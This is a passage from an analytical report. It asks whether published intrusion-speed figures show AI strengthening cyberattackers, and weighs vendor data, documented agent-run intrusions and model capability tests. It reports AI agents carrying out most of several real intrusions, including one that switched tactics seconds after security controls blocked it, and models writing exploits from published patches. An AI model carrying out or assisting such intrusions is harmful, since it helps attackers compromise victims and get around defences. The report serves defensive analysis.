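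CrowdStrike's average probably leaves out many of these organisations because it depends on software they often don't have. Even among financial firms, S-RM recorded a 56% rate of missing coverage by such software.

Suppose well-equipped organisations suffer 100 intrusions in each of two years, and the number that break out falls from 60 to 30. At other organisations, intrusions double from 400 to 800, and all of them break out. A vendor that sees only the well-equipped organisations records half as many breakouts, but the total rises from 460 to 830.

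Cyentia's data show a similar pattern. Since 2008 the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for companies with less than $100 million in revenue. For companies with more than $100 billion, it has fallen by either a third or a half; the study gives both figures. Scholars disagree about which side AI will favour. *Deception and Detection* (2026), an article in *International Security*, argues that it helps defence more than offence. In his 2026 essay, Healey expects AI-driven defences to benefit mainly the best-funded organisations and those protected by large technology companies, while hospitals' old equipment, industrial systems and home routers remain exposed.

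### Combinations that point one way

A shorter time is informative when paired with a second measure that would change differently depending on whether attackers got faster or defenders got better. The combinations below are informative only if the mix of attackers and victims stays the same and the victims include small organisations.

| Combination | Who is gaining |
|---|---|
| Breakout time falls, and the share of intrusions that break out falls in proportion | Defenders |
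| Breakout time falls, the share that breaks out holds steady or rises, and networks are no easier to cross | Attackers |
| Dwell time falls in cases without a ransom demand, and fewer intruders get away with data | Defenders |
| Dwell time falls only where attackers reveal themselves, and losses per case hold steady or rise | Attackers |
| Organisations patch faster, and attackers exploit fewer flaws within a month of disclosure | Defenders |
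| Organisations patch no faster, and attackers exploit more flaws within a month of disclosure and cause greater losses | Attackers |

The 2025 figures don't complete any of these combinations. Breakout time fell, but the share of intrusions in which attackers broke out is missing. Median dwell time rose. Patching slowed, while VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication hardly changed.

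## Whether AI is the cause

Even if attackers did become faster, AI may not be the reason. Premise 3 holds only if other changes can't explain the shorter times and if AI made a difference in the intrusions behind them. Most of the long decline came before AI models could have contributed much to it. Direct evidence of AI running intrusions is limited for 2025 and much stronger for 2026.

### From eight hours to 22 seconds

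Hand-off time, the interval between the first break-in and the moment a second criminal group takes over, fell further than any of the three main measures. Kutscher reports a median of more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025, a fall of roughly 1,300-fold:

8 × 3,600 ÷ 22 ≈ 1,300

Almost all of this happened after the release of ChatGPT, but Mandiant gives a simpler explanation than AI replacing people. Access brokers, the criminals who break in and pass the access to a partner, increasingly install that partner's preferred malware or network tunnel during the first infection. Previously, the partner set up its own tools after taking over the access.

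Other criminals rely on such brokers more than before. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024.

Installing tools in advance may have shortened breakout time as well. Suppose that CrowdStrike starts timing when the broker gets in, and that in one intrusion out of ten the access then lies unused for eight hours. Those waits add 48 minutes to the average:

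0.1 × 8 hours = 48 minutes

Faster handoffs between attackers could lower the average breakout time even if nobody worked any faster. If one in ten of the eCrime intrusions CrowdStrike measured in 2022 included an eight-hour wait for a handoff, removing those waits would have cut the average from 84 minutes to 36. One in ten is the share of all intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data that began with an earlier compromise. But it is unclear how CrowdStrike times intrusions that change hands, so the real effect may be much smaller.

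### Stolen logins, unwatched devices and public code

An intruder with a valid login can skip much of the work of breaking in. In 2025, voice phishing (persuading someone over the phone to give access) became the second most common entry route in Mandiant's cases, at 11%. CrowdStrike reports that such intrusions doubled in the first half of 2026. Attackers also steal access tokens, which keep a user or a program logged in to an online service. Tokens stolen from a software supplier can let them into its customers' accounts. AI can help a caller prepare, but the published counts don't measure how often it does.

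Edge devices, such as routers, help explain why dwell time rose and time to exploit turned negative. China-linked groups can "stay under the radar" on these devices because nobody manages them, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said in Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Attacks Skirt Corporate Defenses With AI, Cloud Intrusions* (2026). Kutscher adds that some groups read passwords and data passing through the device and never have to move on to an ordinary computer. These devices already lacked security software before language models existed.

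Ordinary scripts can also act within seconds. In one wave of attacks described in its 2026 threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike linked about 94% of the events in the first 24 hours to testing with publicly available exploit code. Anyone can run such code against thousands of servers without a language model.

### Who gains from alarming figures

Security companies sell more when customers are worried. In August 2026 CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, told financial analysts that the company's subscription revenue had grown "ever since Mythos", the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*). In a television interview on 2 December, he said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted, and he also pointed to 58% growth in newly added subscription revenue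 (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*).

The figures may still be accurate, and CrowdStrike has better data on intrusions than almost anyone, but a company's choice of which cause to name deserves less trust than its measurements. Other publishers have mixed interests. Google sells both security services and AI models. Anthropic sells the model that attackers misused in many of the documented cases. Its reports may embarrass it, but they also advertise how capable the model is and how closely the company watches for abuse.

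### A timing test

AI can't have caused the part of a decline that came before capable models existed. The next table uses two dividing lines, the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. The first is a month after ChatGPT's release, and the second is more than eight months before Anthropic detected the first documented espionage campaign in which AI did most of the hands-on work. The shares are based on the days or minutes in the series from earlier sections.

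| Measure | Start | 2025 | Share of the fall by the end of 2022 | Share by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 416 days (2011) | 14 days | Over 99% | All |
| eCrime breakout time, from 2018 | Over 9 hours | 29 minutes | At least 89% | At least 96% |
| eCrime breakout time, from 2021 | 98 minutes | 29 minutes | 20% | 72% |
| Mandiant's time to exploit | 63 days (2018–2019) | −7 days | 44% | 83% (by 2023) |
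| Hand-off time | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds | None | Unknown |

The table again rules out AI as a main cause of the long fall in dwell time, but the conclusion for breakout time depends heavily on the starting year. Measuring the fall in minutes also makes the early declines look larger, because breakout times were longer then. In percentage terms, criminals' average breakout time fell by about 43% a year from 2018 to 2021, by 21% a year from 2021 to 2024, and by 40% in 2025.

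Average breakout time fell faster in 2025 than in the previous three years. If it had kept falling by 21% a year, it would have been about 38 minutes, nine minutes longer than the reported figure. This acceleration is the best evidence in the breakout data that AI is speeding up attacks. But criminals had sped up just as quickly before ChatGPT, so a 40% fall in one year could have happened without AI.

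Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* credits AI with a drop in the company's average time from first access to data theft. It says the average fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024 "following the introduction of AI technologies". But the 2021 figure predates ChatGPT, and the 2024 figure predates the documented campaigns run by AI agents. Chatbots that wrote scripts and phishing messages may have contributed in 2023 and 2024, but these two figures can't show whether they did.

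CrowdStrike is more careful about exploitation. It writes that the trend towards faster attacks on new flaws "predates the emergence of frontier AI models", though it expects those models to accelerate the trend.

The test can rule out AI as the cause but can't confirm it. Hand-off time is the clearest example. Its entire published fall came after ChatGPT's release, yet Mandiant attributes the fall to a change in how criminals divide the work.

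### Mandiant and CrowdStrike on 2025

Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. In support, Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from "fundamental human and systemic failures". Mandiant looked for uses of AI in attacks and found some, including a password-stealing program that checked victims' machines for AI tools and used them to search for configuration files.

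CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives AI a much larger role in the same year. According to its foreword, AI sped up phishing and automated reconnaissance, which shortened the time from first access to impact.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike are partly answering different questions, since Mandiant's statement is mainly about why break-ins succeed and CrowdStrike's is about how fast they proceed. Leaving a server unpatched is a human error, but AI may still help an intruder exploit the server sooner. Comparing average breakout times for attackers with and without AI would test CrowdStrike's claim, but the company instead cites an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries".

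That number can rise without any additional attacks. If a group that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using AI, all 100 may then count as AI-enabled. CrowdStrike's totals suggest something like this happened. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026), CrowdStrike's 2026 threat-hunting report shows overall intrusions up by about 4%, compared with 27% a year earlier, even though the company had widened its count to include automated attacks. CrowdStrike's explanation is that attackers are putting more effort into complex campaigns. Either way, the total doesn't show AI multiplying the number of intrusions.

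### Accounts that Anthropic banned

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest study of attackers' AI use. It covers 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified people using its model Claude for malicious cyber activity. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

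Most of these people used AI to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement. Breakout time starts after preparation and ends with the first lateral movement, so in most of these cases the observed use of AI came before breakout time began. A well-prepared script can still save minutes later. But if AI agents had caused the 2025 fall in breakout time, we would expect more accounts to have used Claude for lateral movement.

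Guru and colleagues also give each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score adds up the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the observed or potential impact. An account can therefore score highly without a successful attack, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict success.

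Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports some evidence that AI makes up for missing skill. The least skilled people in its sample used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Nobody knows how many the same people would have used without Claude, and asking a model for help with a technique is easier than using the technique successfully.

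The study did not time any intrusions. It also covers only Claude, and leaves out attackers who used another model, escaped detection or used no AI. Verizon published some of the same results in its 2026 data breach report, so citing Anthropic and Verizon as two independent findings on attackers' use of AI counts one set of accounts twice. The overlap does not affect Verizon's figures on breaches and patching, which come from other sources.

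### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The main direct evidence for 2025 is a single campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. According to a passage quoted in CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own and made requests faster than any human could. Guru and colleagues report that the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

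The 80–90% figure describes how the group divided the work between people and software. It doesn't show how much longer the campaign would have taken without AI, or whether a state with many trained hackers would have reached the same targets without it. CrowdStrike's average breakout time covers only criminals, so the campaign could not have lowered it.

Earlier that year, criminals were using AI mostly for other things. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic (2025) describes fraud cases in which criminals used AI to analyse stolen data, run a shop for stolen payment cards and operate a romance-scam bot. These crimes can do a lot of harm, but they may never involve an intrusion that has a breakout time.

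### Campaigns found on open servers

On 21 October 2026 CrowdStrike published a report on four campaigns between May and August in which AI agents chose and ran commands themselves. The company found the campaigns because all four groups had left the servers holding their agent software open to anyone on the internet. It also learned from the servers which models the groups used, mostly versions of Claude and DeepSeek.

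One group, working in Spanish and English, broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina and took medical records from at least one. Columbus reports that in one of those networks the agent changed tactics 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt. A Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises an article in WIRED. An Indonesian-speaking group, the least skilled of the four, got into several Indonesian government sites and one in Bangladesh.

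The two less skilled groups, one Indonesian-speaking and one Russian-speaking, are the most relevant to whether AI makes attackers more capable. Geller (2026) reports in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* that both used simple, publicly available software to direct their agents and still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concludes that attackers need money for model use more than engineering skill to expand such a campaign. Even so, Meyers told WIRED that people were still directing the attacks. The attacks exploited common, preventable security failings, and in almost all cases the models were older versions.

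Similar campaigns followed in the autumn. CrowdStrike also investigated one against South Korean financial institutions that ended in data theft (CrowdStrike, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). ARTEX is an open-source system of AI agents made for security testing. In October a China-linked group used it to target more than 200 organisations, and CrowdStrike observed 11 days of attacks from one of the group's servers. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group got deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Here too, the server had intermittently exposed the agents' records.

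These records are better evidence of AI use than any measure of speed, because investigators can read what the agent did and where a person stepped in. But CrowdStrike found them on servers that attackers had carelessly left open, which limits what we can infer about attackers in general. More careful groups may be using agents better without anyone noticing. The records also cover only attacks that involved AI, so we can't compare them with attacks by similar groups working without agents to see how much the agents added.

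### Did agentic intrusions triple?

In the same October report, CrowdStrike wrote that its threat hunters had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first. The second half was less than four months old. If the count ran up to the day of publication, the daily rate had risen almost fivefold:

3 × 181 days ÷ 113 days ≈ 4.8

Meyers gave a similar account in September, saying that CrowdStrike had tracked 26 attackers using agents in 30 days, more than in the whole year before (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*).

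Better recognition could explain some of this growth. Dekel and Fakterman (2026) note in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents leave traces of their own, and threat hunters have only recently learned what to look for. If CrowdStrike had recognised a third of these intrusions in the first half of the year and all of them in the second, the count would have tripled with no change in the true number. Such a large improvement within months seems unlikely to explain all of the growth, since independent investigators were also finding more cases. But without the underlying counts and the total number of intrusions, readers can't tell how common the attacks have become.

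Kurtz's "almost half" is even harder to interpret because Thoelcke's account includes no definition of an AI-assisted attack. The term might cover an attack that an agent ran from start to finish, or a phishing email whose grammar a chatbot corrected.

### Ten hours instead of two weeks

In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42 describes a ransomware attack it investigated. The intruder took less than 10 hours to do work that would normally take human teams about two weeks. The attacker gained administrator passwords and control of the company's cloud AI services, but the company's defenses blocked an attempt to plant backdoors. An AI agent wrote an 80-page report on the victim's security failings.

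The attacker told Unit 42 during the ransom negotiations that AI did the work, though an extortionist has reason to appear formidable. The investigators also found evidence of AI use in files passed between agents and parallel calls to several models. An outside analyst, Sanchit Vir Gogia, described the attack as "a human-directed intrusion" with AI handling delegated tasks, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026).

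The two-week comparison is Unit 42's estimate, and the speed-up depends on whether it means two weeks around the clock or ten eight-hour working days. Two weeks around the clock is 336 hours, about 34 times as long as the attack, while ten working days is 80 hours, or eight times as long. An agent that works through the night saves calendar time even if it is no faster than a person at each task. Mandiant's red teams need five to seven days to reach their objectives, which would suggest an even smaller saving.

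Earlier in 2026, Unit 42's head of threat intelligence, Andy Piazza, said in the company's *AI, Automation and Attacks* that it had not seen a meaningful shift in capabilities, and that media coverage made AI-driven attacks look more common than they were. He expected this to change as more attackers adopted AI. His colleague Richard Emerson put more weight on what attackers were already doing with AI, and cited a ransomware case in which an agent had worked from start to finish.

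### AI was used, or AI made the difference

Measuring offensive uplift takes a result with AI and a result without it, and the published cases mostly give only the first.

Microsoft's yearly security report, dated 1 October 2026, states that AI has cut the time needed for credential discovery, lateral movement and data theft from days to minutes, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical.

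| Case or claim | Time with AI | Time without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, ransomware attack | Under 10 hours | About two weeks, by Unit 42's estimate |
| Microsoft, steps after a break-in | Minutes | Days, basis unclear |
| Anthropic, from one stolen token to full control of a cloud system | About 3 hours | Not given |
| Anthropic, theft of access tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours | Not given |
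| CrowdStrike, from a change of tactics to stolen password data | 17 minutes | Not given |

Microsoft's baseline of "days" for lateral movement is puzzling, because CrowdStrike's average breakout time for criminals was already 98 minutes in 2021. Microsoft may mean the time to spread through a whole network rather than to take the first step, or it may be comparing AI-equipped attackers with unusually slow ones. Coker doesn't give the number of cases or explain how they were timed, but does report Microsoft's statement that none of these are new attack methods.

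Some of the times in the table are not fast by older standards. Anthropic reports that in one breach of a software company, the attacker went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. Palo Alto Networks found that in one in five of its 2024 cases, attackers reached the same point in less than an hour. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish these attacks from those of skilled criminals working without AI agents.

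The number of victims is a better sign that AI made a difference. In Anthropic's 34-hour case, AI agents did nearly all the work. The same criminal had broken into a software supplier and taken data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an expert opinion without a measured comparison, but Anthropic's investigators could see which tasks the model carried out.

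There are similar cases outside Anthropic's report. An attacker known as CyberXero used Claude Code to get into the administration pages of 429 websites and stole more than 628,000 records from four Ukrainian organisations, according to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026).

AI agents also fail often. IT Brew reports in *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that the attacker in another campaign used AI agents and manual work against more than 460 targets. Unit 42 could confirm only three successful exploits, or about 0.7%, though there may have been others it couldn't see. A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try hundreds of targets with little effort. But counting all 460 as evidence of AI's power would treat attempts as successes.

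### Flaws that AI discovered

If AI were finding flaws that are unusually useful to attackers, attackers should exploit them more often than other flaws. Garrity combined his list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, and compared both with VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI, or 1.3%, compared with the usual rate of about 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

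There were only 14 cases, so if the flaws were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.8% and 2.2%. The result is evidence against attackers exploiting AI-found flaws several times as often as others, but it doesn't rule out their doing so 50% more often. Many of the flaws were also new, so the count doesn't include any later attacks on them. The 1.4% is also calculated differently, by dividing the number of flaws first known to be exploited in that half-year, including old ones, by the number of CVEs published in the same period.

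The 1.3% finding concerns flaws that researchers found with AI and then disclosed, often so that vendors could patch them. It does not measure how attackers use AI. If an attacker finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret, the flaw won't appear on either list. If somebody later detects the attack, the flaw enters the catalogue as a zero-day, with no sign that AI was involved. The figure also leaves out any exploits that attackers write with AI for flaws discovered years ago.

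Anthropic's September report describes a case that VulnCheck's comparison would miss. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search network device software for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). Some of these may turn out to be harmless, but even a few real ones would match what some well-funded teams hope to find in a month.

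VulnCheck's other result is more relevant to attackers' behavior. The number of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure barely changed up to mid-2026. That count includes attacks with or without AI, so it should have risen if AI had greatly expanded the early exploitation of new flaws by then.

### 2025 and 2026 compared

For 2025, the evidence supports the claim that many attackers used AI, mainly to prepare, and that one state-sponsored group had AI carry out most of a campaign. It does not support the claim that AI was a main cause of that year's shorter times. Take the nine minutes by which average breakout time fell below its earlier trend. If agents broke out instantly and everyone else averaged 38 minutes, agents would have had to carry out 24% of the criminal intrusions that spread:

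1 − 29 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.24

Nothing published about 2025 suggests that criminals used agents on that scale. A smaller gain spread over many attackers is more plausible. If AI-written scripts had made every criminal 24% quicker, the average would have fallen by the same amount, and investigators would have found no agents. The published data can't distinguish that effect from the effect of better stolen logins or tools installed in advance.

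The evidence for 2026 is much stronger. Investigators at Anthropic, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 have documented agents running large parts of real intrusions, for criminals as well as states, and could often read the agents' records. In several of these cases, AI very probably let a few people attack more victims than they could have without it. The success of the two less skilled groups in CrowdStrike's report suggests that AI also made up for some of their lack of skill, though their victims had left ordinary weaknesses unfixed.

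It is uncertain how far AI's role extends beyond the documented cases. CrowdStrike's count of agentic intrusions is growing quickly, but the starting number is unknown. The strongest evidence that AI is helping attackers comes from a year for which no average breakout time has been published yet.

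## Whether the figures arrive early enough

A figure could correctly show that AI is making attackers stronger and still arrive too late to be a warning. Somebody has to discover each intrusion, the publisher has to compile its report, and enough data have to build up to tell a real change from chance.

### How old the cases are

Verizon's annual report is the slowest of the main ones. Its 2026 edition came out in May and covers November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Rapid7 (2026) also publishes quarterly data, which are more recent.

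| Publication | Period covered | Published | Age of newest case | Age of oldest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, yearly threat report | January to December 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 2 months | 14 months |
| Mandiant, M-Trends | January to December 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 3 months | 15 months |
| Verizon, data breach report | November 2024 to October 2025 | May 2026 | 7 months | 19 months |
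| Rapid7, quarterly report | January to March 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| CrowdStrike, threat-hunting report | July 2025 to June 2026 | 3 August 2026 | 1 month | 13 months |

These are the figures' ages on the day of publication, and a yearly figure then remains the latest for another year. In early December 2026, the newest average breakout time was still based on intrusions from 11 to 23 months earlier.

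A yearly average also mixes the months before a change with the months after it. Suppose criminals' average breakout time halved from 29 minutes to 14.5 on 1 July 2026. If each half of the year had the same number of cases, the 2026 average would be about 22 minutes. The full drop would first appear in the 2027 average, which CrowdStrike would publish in February 2028 if it kept to its schedule, almost 20 months after the change.

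Readers can also mistake old data for evidence of newer events. In Verizon's report, the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20% to 31%. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, Verizon suggests that attackers may already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws. The report appeared six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but its data end more than five months before the announcement. Help Net Security points out that the data predate the surge in attackers' AI-assisted search for flaws. In Rapid7's quarterly data, which end a week before the announcement, exploited flaws accounted for 38% of the incidents it investigated, and Rapid7 likewise links the shift to AI.

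Faster publication makes some measures less accurate. CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of flaws with public exploit code took place within 48 hours of the code's release. The company published this figure 34 days after the period ended. If code came out in late June, the count could include only attacks within the first few days, the same truncation that distorts the Zero Day Clock. CrowdStrike could follow every flaw for 31 days, as VulnCheck does, but it would then have to wait 31 days after the last release to calculate the figure.

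### Intrusions found a year late

Dwell time has a further delay, because Mandiant counts an intrusion in the year somebody finds it. If a spy broke in on 7 April 2026, the day Mythos Preview was announced, and stayed hidden as long as the average BRICKSTORM intruder, the case would probably not enter a published median until March 2028.

When spies get better at hiding, the data may even look reassuring at first. In the next example, one espionage intrusion begins every month. Each intrusion that begins before January 2026 lasts four months before the victim finds it. From that month on, the spies use AI to hide, and each new intrusion lasts ten months.

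| Year | Espionage cases found | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12 | 4 months |
| 2026 | 6 | 4 months |
| 2027 | 12 | 10 months |

In 2026 victims find the last four of the shorter intrusions and only two of the longer ones. The spies have become much harder to detect and the number of cases found halves, but their median dwell time stays the same. The median for all intruders would probably fall, because the total would include fewer long espionage cases.

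### Capability tests in 2026

Researchers can test a model before attackers have it. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted partners. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the simulation's 32 steps.

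*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures how well models write exploits. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less certain that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also started spending far more on looking for them.

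AISI then built harder simulations. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI ran the test from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, and published the results on 1 December.

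Incident figures can't reflect a model that attackers don't have yet. By early December, neither CrowdStrike nor Mandiant had published an average breakout time or median dwell time for any part of 2026. Of the three measures, only time to exploit had data from after April, and VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure had hardly changed. The 2026 jump therefore showed up first in capability tests.

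CrowdStrike published its 29-minute average breakout time six weeks before the Mythos Preview announcement. The average covers intrusions from 2025, so the new model can't have sped them up. Earlier models might have, but AISI has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023, before those intrusions took place.

Tests can also give early warning of a change in a particular measure. According to a summary dated 29 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. It did so after developers had published the fixes in the source code but before users received the update. If attackers did the same, Mandiant's time to exploit would be negative for those flaws, because Mandiant counts from the release of the patch.

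### Time to prepare

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's monitoring. The interval before open-weight models match the best closed ones gives defenders time to prepare. On 16 October Epoch AI estimated this interval at six to seven months for hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two models released earlier in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

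If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, an ability that appeared in a closed model in April would reach them in October or November. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump made in April. Attackers don't always have to wait for open-weight models, since some of the groups in CrowdStrike's October report used Claude, a closed model.

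The yearly averages are too slow for this interval. If cases are spread evenly over the year, the average case in CrowdStrike's yearly report is about eight months old when the report is published. If the attacker used an open-weight model, that model would have been six to seven months behind the best closed models, so the report would reflect what the best models could do more than 14 months earlier.

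### Losses and policy

The published series offer little evidence that these measures give early warning of losses, though a measure that lags behind AI capability could still do so. Average breakout time fell by 23% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. Ransomware revenue also fell in 2024, and the median ransom payment in Verizon's latest data was lower than a year earlier. Dwell time fell while the median loss per incident rose steeply.

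The series are also too short for a good test. CrowdStrike has published five comparable yearly average breakout times for criminals, from 2021 to 2025, which gives four changes to compare with later losses. The average fell each time, so any loss figure that rose every year would seem to confirm that faster breakouts lead to greater losses.

Officials' warnings in 2026 followed capability tests more closely than incident figures. AISI writes that the abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings to act. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the design of AISI's hardest simulation, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) when the results came out. Speed also played some part. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* summarises a joint warning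 from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The warning lists a shorter time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and lower barriers for attackers, among the effects of AI.

### Did 29 minutes break the trend?

Before a falling average can serve as a warning, someone has to show that it fell faster than expected. Criminals' average breakout time was 98, 84, 62 and 48 minutes in 2021 to 2024. A straight line through the logarithms of these values represents a constant percentage fall each year:

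ln(minutes) = 4.254 − 0.2445 × (year − 2022.5)

The slope corresponds to a fall of about 22% a year, and the line predicts 38 minutes for 2025. The four points scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.048 on the logarithmic scale. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the next value 95% of the time if the trend continues, is

3.642 ± 4.30 × 0.048 × √(1 + 1/4 + 2.5²/5)

The terms under the root account for the scatter of a new point and the uncertainty of the line. The multiplier is 4.30 because only four points are available to estimate the line and its scatter. With many points it would be about 2. Converted back to minutes, the interval runs from about 28 to 53.

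The reported 29 minutes is just inside the prediction interval. If the trend had continued, a value at least this far from the prediction, in either direction, would have occurred about 7% of the time. This suggests a break from the trend but doesn't clearly show one. At the 90% level that Epoch AI uses for Mythos Preview, the interval is 31 to 48 minutes, which excludes 29 minutes.

The result also depends on the starting year. If we add criminals' 2018 average, taken as nine hours, the trend line gives about 27 minutes for 2025, so the reported 29 minutes is slightly slower than the trend. This fit is weaker because CrowdStrike may have selected cases differently in 2018, but it shows that we can conclude little from the series.

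With so few data points, only a very large change would be clear. The 2025 average would have had to be about 28% below the trend to fall outside the 95% interval. A new trend line through all five values predicts 24 minutes for 2026, with an interval of about 15 to 39 minutes. Average breakout time would therefore have to fall by about half in one year to stand out, and nobody would know until CrowdStrike published the 2026 average in 2027, if it still publishes the figure then.

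### What more detailed data would add

CrowdStrike announced the 29-minute average without the number of cases behind it. If breakout times follow the exponential pattern used earlier, the standard error of an average m from n cases is

m ÷ √n

The 95% margin around 29 minutes would be about 6 minutes either way with 100 cases and less than 2 minutes with 1,000. A case count would let readers judge how much of a yearly change could be due to chance, but not whether the kinds of intruders or victims had changed.

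Monthly averages would show when a change happened. A sudden drop in the month after criminals gained access to a new model would be better evidence of AI's effect than the same drop spread over three years. They would also provide 48 points for 2021 to 2024 instead of four. Each point would vary more because it would cover fewer cases, but analysts could estimate that variation much better.

Full distributions could reveal a new kind of attacker while it was still rare. Suppose that intruders average 38 minutes, and AI agents averaging one minute then take over 5% of intrusions. The overall average would fall only to about 36 minutes.

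| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time | 38 min | 36.2 min |
| Breakouts within two minutes | 5.1% | 9.2% |

In a month with 100 cases, the fall in the average is only half its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. The rise in very fast breakouts is almost two standard errors. A small group of very fast intruders barely changes the average, although they are the ones a warning system should notice.

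### False alarms and detection delay

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, plots a measure each period and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a preset limit. The limit determines how often the chart gives a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change.

For example, suppose CrowdStrike published the average time of 100 breakouts each month. If the true average is 38 minutes, the monthly figure has a standard error of 3.8 minutes. The next table compares alarm limits two and three standard errors below 38 minutes, assuming the monthly averages are normally distributed.

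| Alarm if the monthly average is below | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the true average falls to 34 min | Average delay if it falls to 29 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.4 min | 44 months | 7 months | 1.5 months |
| 26.6 min | 62 years | 68 months | 5 months |

The stricter limit almost never gives a false alarm, but it takes more than five years to detect a 10% fall. The looser limit detects it much sooner but gives a false alarm about every four years. That rate may be acceptable for one measure, but an agency that watched 20 independent measures would get a false alarm about every two months. In practice, the limit would also have to fall over time. Otherwise, the decline that began before capable AI models would set off the alarm by itself.

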